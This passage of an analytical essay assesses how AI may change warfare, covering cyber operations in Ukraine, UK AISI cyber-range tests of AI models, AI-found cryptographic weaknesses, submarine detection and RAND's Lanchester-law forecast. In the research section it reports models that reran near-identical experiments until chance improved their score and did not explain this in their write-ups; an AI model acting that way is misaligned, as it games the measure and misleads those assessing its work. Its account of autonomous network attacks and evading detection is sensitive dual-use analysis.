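Many Western observers therefore expected all-out cyberattacks when Russia prepared to invade Ukraine in 2022, and the US cybersecurity agency feared another NotPetya (Atlantic Council, *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, 2025). About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks in the first six weeks. Yet Ukraine's government and army kept working. Bateman concluded in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations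 in Ukraine* (2022) that these operations had apparently had little military impact.

Some analysts dispute this. An essay in Al Majalla argues that Russia ran a coordinated cyber campaign to give its forces an early advantage, and that preconceptions kept analysts from seeing it. The timing of the satellite attack supports the claim about coordination, but it doesn't show what the campaign achieved. More than a year and a half into the war, *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023) still found no consensus among experts on how to interpret the evidence. Spying is especially hard to assess because, when it succeeds, it leaves little evidence for outsiders to count.

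Bateman told SC Media that armed forces can reasonably call cyberspace a domain of operations, like land or sea, but he worries that the word "domain" leads people to assume cyberspace matters as much as the others.

### Why the effects were small

Bateman attributes the small impact to Russia's limitations, the defenders' efforts, the circumstances of this war and the general nature of cyberspace and warfare. Four more specific reasons stand out in the record.

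**Gaining access takes time.** In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers. According to Ukraine's security service, the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. They lost most of that access once they used it, whereas a missile crew can strike a new target the next day.

**Effects are hard to control.** NotPetya hit companies far from Ukraine, including some in Russia. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a "subversive trilemma" in which attackers usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control against one another.

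**Defenders recover.** Kyivstar restored its services in about eight days. The security service said the attack had little effect on the military, which did not depend on commercial phone networks. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law so that the government could move its data to cloud servers to protect it from hackers and missiles.

**Missiles are often a simpler way to disable infrastructure than cyberattacks.** In November 2022 Ukraine's prime minister said that Russian strikes had disabled almost half of the country's energy system. Engineers can restart a hacked substation within hours, but may need months to replace a destroyed transformer.

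The last reason applies mainly to open war. A state that wants to cause damage without starting a war, or to reach a target beyond the range of its missiles, may still prefer a cyberattack. Russia may also have saved some cyber tools for a war with NATO. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that Russia held back, since it had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal. He is probably right about tools that worked only in Ukraine, but his argument is weaker for tools that would also work against NATO, because using them would have warned other targets.

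### The British test results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed half of the steps on average.

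| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, with industrial controls | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
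| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building, is its hardest range. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger security than The Last Ones. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberate route for attackers to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to take administrative control of the research part of the network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

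AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was short-range, concerned only capability, and came from people who knew the test and the models very well, yet it was proved wrong within the year.

The model broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably, though it might still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Because every run attacked the same network, the results don't measure what share of other networks the model could break into.

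AISI also measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the next two models had exceeded that trend. Over two years, the length would grow by a factor of 8 at the first rate and about 34 at the second, so three months of new data changed the two-year forecast by a factor of about four. The longest task in the test set takes a human 12 hours, and the best models now complete nearly all of the long tasks, so the set can no longer measure further progress.

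### From a test success to a military effect

AISI turned off the safeguards that normally stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. A government with its own model could do the same, so this condition matters more for crime than for war. Other differences between the test and a military operation are more important:

| What the test lacked | Observation that would close the gap |
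|---|---|
| People or AI systems responding to the attack | Models succeed about as often against a skilled security team that can cut them off |
| A start from outside the network | Models gain their own way in, on many different networks |
| A need for lasting control | Models keep access for weeks while defenders update systems and search for intruders, then cause an effect on a chosen day |
| A link to a military campaign | In a free-play exercise or a war, forces with the cyber effect achieve something that similar forces without it do not |

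The lack of active defenders may be the largest gap in the test. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but nobody was monitoring the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 percent on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52 percent on tasks that involved avoiding detection, up from 51 percent. Irregular also found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the word evidently covers a wide range of defences. If stealth is improving more slowly than other skills, results from unmonitored networks will overstate progress against monitored ones.

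A setup error gave the models the extra starting access. They had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside separately, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The difference between the two may be small for ordinary companies, because attackers with modest skills often get in. Among large British organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or a flaw in public-facing software, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The same reasoning does not apply to military networks with no internet connection.

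Lasting control is harder than a short test suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5 percent chance each day of finding an intruder. An attacker who needs 15 hours stays hidden about 97 percent of the time, but one who must wait 30 days for an invasion stays hidden only about 21 percent of the time.

Laboratory tests cannot show how a cyberattack would contribute to a military campaign. Taking over a company's research network in 15 hours is useful for espionage, but it does not stop tanks. A military planner needs to know which system to disable, when, for how long, and what the army will do while it is down. Disarming a nuclear power with a cyberattack would require even more.

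Some of the test conditions did not favour the models. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

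Real AI-assisted attacks have so far caused limited harm. In late November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said AI had apparently enabled it. Benefit and pension payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The government has not said which AI tools the attackers used. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. It found that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than ordinary attacks, but that they exploited old weaknesses and did nothing ordinary attackers could not do.

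### The case that AI removes the old limits

Skilled labour was scarce in every earlier cyber campaign. Much of the case for a cyber revolution rests on AI supplying it, as in Mitre's example of a million programmers. With it, a state could study thousands of targets at once, replace lost access immediately, and write a separate tool for each network rather than release a worm that spreads everywhere. This would ease at least three of the four limits that held Russia back.

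One Patriot missile costs $3.4 million, enough for an attacker to buy about 20,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. But multiplying 20,000 by the success rate on Zero Energy to estimate the number of successful attacks would repeat the mistake behind Britain's casualty estimates of the 1930s.

Speed may matter more than price. Attackers used to break in months ahead because they could not be sure of getting in on the day they needed to. If an AI system can break in within 15 hours, its owner can wait until war is certain, which gives defenders little chance to find an intruder beforehand and reduces the need for lasting control. But defenders are most alert when war seems close, and they may disconnect important systems just as the attack begins.

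Weisiger accepts that cyber operations are plausibly where AGI would most clearly outperform humans, but he sees no reliable way for it to reach a computer cut off from every outside network. Stuxnet did reach isolated computers, probably on a USB drive that someone carried in. That operation took years and needed people on the ground, so isolation does limit the speed and scale of attacks, though it does not guarantee safety.

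The labour argument also assumes that a shortage of labour was the main constraint. But Russia had skilled hackers and years of experience inside Ukrainian networks. If its cyber operations achieved little because missiles did the same job better, a million more hackers would change less than Mitre's example suggests.

### The case that defenders can patch first

Defenders can use the same labour, with the advantages that they own the network, can read its settings and may search it openly. In two weeks, AISI staff used leading models to find and fix several real flaws in a test version of their own research platform, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Defenders may also get the best models first. Haigh said that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expected downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

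Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and AI may not speed up every step. In an invented example, both sides find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 20 days to exploit it. The defender needs 30 days to fix it, 10 for engineering and 20 for testing, approval and waiting for a chance to restart equipment. The network is therefore exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts both the attacker's work and the defender's engineering to one day, the fix still takes 21 days, and the exposure doubles to 20 days even though both sides have the same AI. If the defender had a four-month head start instead, the network would never be exposed to that flaw.

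So the defender's prospects depend on adoption. Haigh advises organisations to fix serious flaws within hours rather than days, and admits that none of his advice is new. Many organisations have ignored it for years. Armed forces may be slower still, especially with old equipment or during combat. A head start also does not protect against a state that builds its own leading model or keeps the flaws it finds secret for use in war.

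Defenders may still win in the long run, as a RAND forecast predicts, because each repaired flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to find. For that to happen, software makers must add new flaws more slowly than AI removes old ones. In a war, the years before defenders catch up could matter more than which side eventually has the advantage.

### How far the test results should move a forecast

Between April and December 2026, the best result on AISI's cyber ranges improved from three successes in ten runs on a weakly defended network to success in every run on a hardened one. This is strong evidence that AI can conduct difficult cyberattacks without help, but much weaker evidence that such attacks will decide a war.

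Suppose someone gives that forecast a 10 percent chance, and would have expected a result like Zero Energy by the end of 2026 with 12 percent probability if the forecast were true and 10 percent if it were false. The result is surprising either way, but it is only 1.2 times as likely if the forecast is true, so their estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 12. If models also beat a skilled security team in a free-play exercise and delayed a simulated invasion, and this was three times as likely if the forecast was true, that evidence alone would raise the estimate from 10 percent to 25. Someone astonished by the Zero Energy result can easily make the larger change when only the smaller one is justified.

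Official forecasts mostly address whether AI will be used in cyber operations, not whether it will be decisive. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is better than most of the old warnings because it has a date and can be checked, but one short disruption at a water company could fulfil it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service was less specific in December, predicting "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. She spoke in the same week that AI companies disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects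 the internet.

Capability tests also quickly become too easy. A network that took five months to build was compromised by the first Astra model AISI tried, and a score of 12 out of 12 cannot show further progress. AISI can build a harder range in a few months, but evidence about wartime effects comes mainly from wars, and the governments fighting them keep much of it secret.

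## Submarine detection, code-breaking and faster research

Most forecasts of AI in war concern jobs that AI would do inside a force, such as steering a drone or breaking into a network. AI could also speed up the research behind every other weapon. Forecasts that assume the old pace of research would then all be wrong, including O'Hanlon's, which rely on major weapons taking about 20 years to develop. How much AI would speed up each field depends on what holds that field back. The physics of seawater and slow trials at sea limit submarine detection, while progress in code-breaking depends mostly on finding the right mathematics.

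### Why missile submarines are hard to find

Missile submarines provide a second-strike capability because they are hard for an enemy to find and destroy. Pruet and colleagues therefore treat the submarines' survivability as central to strategic stability. The United States plans only twelve Columbia-class boats, and some will always be in port, so an enemy that could track even a few at sea would gain a great deal.

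Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio and radar waves very quickly. The skin depth is the distance over which a wave loses about 63 percent of its strength. In seawater it is roughly:

skin depth in metres = 250 / √(frequency in hertz)

At 10 megahertz, a shortwave radio frequency, the skin depth in seawater is 8 centimetres. At 100 hertz it is 25 metres, which is enough for navies to send short orders to submerged submarines, but the wavelength is too long to locate one.

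In the 1990s some advocates of a military revolution predicted that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. O'Hanlon rejected this in 2000, noting that electromagnetic radiation generally can't penetrate more than 100 to 200 metres of water, and that only blue-green light has a realistic chance of passing 100. Sound travels much further, but sonar already looked like a mature technology. In 2018 he kept his forecasts of moderate progress in sonar and magnetic detection.

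The point about radiation is much stronger than the one about sonar. Research will not make seawater transparent to radar. But calling sonar "mature" is a judgement about what engineers have thought of so far, and faster research might change that. For example, better software might combine faint sounds from thousands of cheap underwater microphones.

### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and seawater does not block that distortion. Aircraft have used magnetic sensors to hunt submarines since the Second World War, usually from within several hundred metres. The signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must detect a signal eight times weaker to double its range. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would have only ten times the range.

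Quantum magnetometers measure a magnetic field by its effect on atoms or superconducting circuits. Navies have flown simple versions for decades, but newer designs are more sensitive. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported towing one behind a drone in a test at sea. Background noise is often a bigger limit than sensitivity. Waves moving salt water, rocks on the seabed and solar storms all produce magnetic signals, and a more sensitive instrument picks up more of those too. Public reports describe sensitive instruments and short trials, which don't show that a navy could track a missile submarine across an open ocean. But navies would hide their best results, so the public record is a weak guide to the state of the art.

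A real breakthrough in submarine detection would require many aircraft as well as better sensors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a submarine patrols a million square kilometres. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour with a sensor range of 500 metres sweeps a strip one kilometre wide, so it needs 2,500 hours to cover the area. With a range of 5 kilometres it needs 250 hours, and a hundred such aircraft need two and a half. The submarine would then be at serious risk of detection, if the sensors raised few false alarms. But somebody would have to build the hundred aircraft and keep them flying far from shore.

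### A century of research in a decade

Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the science would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine would not yet have made its first patrol, but the science would already be about fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected at that submarine's retirement. They offer this scenario as an illustration and do not predict dates.

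The scenario assumes that AI speeds up the whole process. Some steps take about as long however clever the researchers are, such as building sensors, waiting for ships and recording the noise of an ocean through its seasons. If a share f of the work cannot go faster and the rest goes ten times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/10)

With f at 30 percent, the overall speed-up is 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its part of the work instantly, the speed-up would be only 3.3. The table assumes that the faster research starts in 2030 and that the last boat retires in 2084.

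| Share of work AI cannot speed up | Overall speed-up | Science in 2040 matches the old forecast for | Science reaches the old forecast for 2084 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 times | 2083 | 2040 |
| 30 percent | 2.7 times | 2057 | 2050 |
| 60 percent | 1.6 times | 2046 | 2065 |

Nobody has measured the fixed share for undersea sensing. If it is 30 percent, the change by 2040 would be much smaller than in the original scenario, but the submarine would still be in difficulty. By about 2050, with more than 30 years left to serve, it would face sensors that its designers expected only at the end of its life. AI might also shrink the fixed share by replacing some sea trials with simulations, although engineers would need real measurements to check the simulations.

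A bigger weakness in the scenario is that it measures progress in years of research, even though a year of research can achieve very little. At 20 percent every 20 years, which O'Hanlon would call moderate progress, a century of research multiplies performance by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. That would increase a magnetic sensor's range by only about a third. Faster research threatens submarines mainly if it finds an approach that outperforms the old trend. This could happen, but a tenfold speed-up does not guarantee it. Navies with submarines would also have AI to help them design decoys and quieter machinery.

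### What AI found in cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. As Gongora explains in *Digital security*, a computer can easily multiply two very large prime numbers, but even the most powerful conventional computers would take impractically long to recover them from the product. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could recover the primes efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

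AI began to find cryptographic weaknesses before anyone had built a quantum computer powerful enough to break widely used encryption. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

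The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December were more serious. Each company had been testing unreleased models when it discovered, independently of the other, flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because these flaws are mathematical, the lasting fix is to replace the affected algorithms. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

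American officials had already responded on 2 December, in two statements that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but the NSA and two other agencies said jointly that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the statements concern different questions. Well-implemented encryption is safe for now, but spies can store encrypted messages and read them once an attack becomes practical.

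Britain responded more calmly the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, he kept the existing deadlines of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, and said 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

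The December findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also do not break RSA-2048, the version that banks rely on, according to the Financial Times. Rumours that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048 had spread widely in late November. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system, was affected. He said AI companies had briefed him. The two accounts are compatible, because a new method can greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical.

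Much of the confusion came from four separate Anthropic papers, also published at the end of November. They included a theoretical quantum attack on two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky explains that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs.

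### Why a code can fail without warning

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the inventor of a code-breaking method can often check it at a desk, because the method is a piece of text. For a complete attack, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK, anyone can run the program for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Neither kind of check requires a factory or test range that a satellite could photograph, and the victim's messages show no sign of having been read.

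Governments have kept mathematical discoveries of this kind secret for decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what was essentially the RSA encryption algorithm. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently and published it in 1977, but GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. A rival can therefore keep a discovery secret for decades, although others may find the same result within a few years. The time between OpenAI's and Anthropic's discoveries of weaknesses appears to have been much shorter.

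Even when hints leak out, outsiders can misread them. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* traces the November rumours partly to a new group of researchers who were preparing to review code-breaking results, and to a workshop organiser who changed the title of a session on "the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Many people wrongly concluded from these clues that RSA-2048 had been broken.

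Some attacks need a great deal of hardware. In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. By the usual formula for the best published method, RSA-2048 needs about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a billion years on the same chips. No country could build enough chips to make that attack practical, but a better algorithm could, and outsiders might not notice the algorithm until somebody used it.

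Replacing cryptography takes much longer than breaking it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA's warning covers the systems behind military command and control and weapons. In some of that equipment, the parts that check whether new software is genuine are difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the hardware. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the Pentagon's targets are 2030 for its most important systems and 2031 for the rest of the force.

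Stored messages extend the danger. A message is at risk if:

years until the system is upgraded + years the message must stay secret > years until an attack works

If a force sends a plan in 2030 that must stay secret for ten years, the plan is safe only if no attack on the system that carried it works before 2040, even if the force upgrades its network in 2031. Breaking the code would not be enough to win a war, because the enemy would also have to intercept the message and make good use of it.

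### How well AI does research

The case that AI speeds up research is already strong in mathematics. In 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. AI companies also describe large gains in their own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but that AI systems cannot yet design their own successors without human help.

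Independent tests of AI research have produced weaker results. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither explained this properly in its write-up.

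In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, although 9 of 11 experts surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Their work fell short because of poor judgement. For example, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

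Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But the scores were low enough that mild bias would not explain them, and repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults.

Pruet and colleagues offer a good explanation for why AI can prove famous theorems and still write poor papers. They argue that deep learning will eventually solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, and if checking takes little computing power, an AI can make thousands of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is over 99 percent. But a navy cannot run 5,000 trials at sea, and no program can reliably determine whether an AI agent's paper answers an interesting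 question.

However, a measurable goal does not guarantee originality. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, AI agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best agents did much better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method.

These tests may already understate what AI can do. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed AISI's hardest cyber test, which its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed every time. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the older models but lower than the human method, even though it had probably seen the paper during training. The tests are good evidence that mid-2026 models could not run a research programme alone, but much weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028. They also concern AI research, where an experiment can finish within hours. AI would face the same problems of judgement in undersea sensing research,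 where experiments are much slower.

### A forecast by domain

If AI speeds up reasoning more than experiments and production, military surprise is likeliest where reasoning is most of the work:

| Field | What progress mainly needs | How people check a result | Likely warning for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking | Mathematics, sometimes with a lot of computing | Run a program or check a proof | Possibly none |
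| Finding software flaws | Reading and testing code | Attack a copy of the software | Little |
| AI training methods | Ideas and computing time | Repeat noisy experiments | Little, until someone releases a model |
| Submarine detection | Sensors, ocean data and sea trials | Find real submarines repeatedly | Probably years, though navies would hide results |
| Drones and missiles in large numbers | Factories, materials and trained crews | Trials and combat | Months to years |

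On this evidence, a sudden break in a widely used code before 2030 is considerably more likely than an ocean where submarines can no longer hide by 2040, though nobody can reliably estimate either probability. The code break may matter less, because a force can change its codes, at great expense, whereas a country that could no longer hide its submarines might have no quick replacement.

The fields also affect one another. Navies already have microphones on the seabed and years of recordings from them. If AI found a much better way to pick out a submarine's sound from the noise, navies could deploy it as a software update, without new factories and with few visible signs. An enemy might also learn where a submarine is going by decrypting the messages of the people who plan its patrols. The weakest protection for a submarine built to last until the 2080s could then be the cryptography its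 navy uses on shore.

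## RAND's forecast of four military contests and its rivals

Faster research could surprise an enemy in one field, such as code-breaking. Burdette and colleagues (2026) at RAND considered a broader change, in which AI means that human intelligence no longer limits anything an armed force does. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they asked who would gain in four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap weapons, deception and, in the long run, the defenders of networks. They expect command to change less and to keep combining central aims with local initiative.

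RAND's forecast assumes that the capability will exist and focuses on who would benefit, with little about when. RAND calls the work a preliminary assessment. Its summary gives no dates or probabilities, so nobody will be able to score the forecast as O'Hanlon scored his for 2020, and its value depends on the reasoning.

It is useful to assume that AI has unlimited cleverness because that leaves only the problems cleverness can't solve, such as too few aircraft or too little information. The summary also advises the United States to expect sophisticated, adaptive adversaries and warns against counting on an "unassailable" lead in AI. The forecast therefore applies much better to a war between rivals with similar AI than to one in which one side is two years ahead, which is the case that advocates of a decisive lead have in mind.

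### Why 950 cheap aircraft might beat 300 better ones

RAND's argument for quantity uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the example, in which 300 autonomous fighters lose to 950 cheaper ones even though each of the 300 is nine times as lethal as its opponents.

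Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one aircraft on each side destroys enemy aircraft. If every aircraft can always find a target, then:

rate of A's losses = b × B

rate of B's losses = a × A

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives Lanchester's square law:

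aA² − bB² = constant

A side's strength is the quality of its aircraft times the square of their number, and the stronger side wins. The number is squared because a larger force does more shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more aircraft. In RAND's example, the 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the 950 have 950², or 902,500. The cheaper side wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the 92,500 difference.

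ScienceBlog writes that each expensive fighter can kill nine enemies for every one lost. Under the square law, that is true only while the two sides have equal numbers. If 300 expensive fighters face 950 cheaper ones, they start by killing about 2.8 enemies for each loss, and this ratio falls as the battle continues. Over the whole battle, the cheaper side loses 646 aircraft and destroys all 300 expensive ones.

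If the exchange stayed at nine to one throughout, Lanchester's linear law would apply instead. Under this law, each side's losses depend on both numbers:

rate of A's losses = b × A × B

rate of B's losses = a × A × B

The same steps now give aA − bB = constant. The 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the other side, so they win with about 194 left. The side with the cheaper aircraft would need more than 2,700 of them to win.

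The square law applies when fire is aimed and every aircraft is in range of the enemy, has the enemy's location and can switch to a new target as soon as the old one falls. The linear law applies to a series of one-on-one duels, in which extra aircraft have to wait their turn, and to blind fire into an area, where having more aircraft in the area gives the enemy more to hit.

Small changes to the example can reverse the result even under the square law:

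| Battle | Winner | Winner's aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, 300 against 950 | The cheaper side | 304 |
| Square law, 300 against 850 | The better aircraft | 99 |
| Square law, 300 against two groups of 475, one after the other | The better aircraft | 200 |
| Linear law, 300 against 950 | The better aircraft | 194 |

The 950 aircraft could easily arrive in waves, such as two groups of 475, because cheap aircraft tend to have short ranges and may fly from several bases. Real battles also fall between the two laws. If strength equals quality × number^p, where p is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law, the 950 aircraft in RAND's example win only if p is above about 1.91, which is very close to the square law. Attempts to fit either law to the records of real battles have had mixed results.

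The case for quantity also depends on price. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. If each of the 300 better fighters cost as much as a J-20, the 950 cheap ones would cost about two-thirds as much in total. When the better fighters are nine times as good, cheap ones are the better buy under the square law if each costs less than a third as much, but under the linear law only if each costs less than a ninth. RAND's estimate puts the cheap fighter at just over a fifth of the J-20's price, so the same budget favours quantity under the square law and quality under the linear law.

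Robotic aircraft could widen the price gap because they need no ejection seats or life support. A force could store them for years like missiles, with no pilots to train in peacetime. But ScienceBlog also warns that militaries may be tempted to add expensive extras to each robot, which would raise the price again.

The ninefold edge comes from the Messerschmitt Me 262, a German jet that RAND's researchers credit with about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. They treat it as roughly the best one side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft from one war is weak evidence for such a limit, and the equations leave out that American pilots often attacked the jets during takeoff or landing. American tank losses in the 1991 Gulf War were about a hundredth of Iraq's, though Iraq was hardly an equally sophisticated opponent.

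The square law makes a good case that a force should stop assuming quality will win, but it does not establish that 950 cheap aircraft would beat 300 good ones over the Taiwan Strait, for example. RAND's summary is more careful than its most quoted example. In the summary, RAND expects expensive platforms to keep important roles and cheap ones to have a growing advantage only in "some applications". The war in Ukraine is consistent with that narrower claim, since cheap drones cause most casualties there but have not brought a quick victory.

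### Why better sensors may not end hiding

Around 2000, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that AI might do more to prevent this than to bring it about. Edward Geist also co-wrote RAND's forecast, which develops the same idea.

Deception worked in past wars but was haphazard. British planners in the Second World War convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Calais instead of in Normandy, although one account likened their methods to those of college students planning a hoax. Commanders also hesitated to commit troops and equipment to a trick that the enemy might see through. Geist and Blumenthal propose "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception systematically. It could place decoys, generate false radio traffic and arrange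 real equipment so that sensors produce confusing data. According to ScienceBlog, RAND's report adds another method, moving troops while no satellite is overhead.

The hider starts with a large advantage because an army has complete data on its own tanks and trucks and can train software to imitate them. The enemy has to learn what those vehicles look like from whatever its sensors collect, and the army can plant fakes in that data. Geist and Blumenthal were writing about the image generators of 2019. Today's are far better, which strengthens this part of their case.

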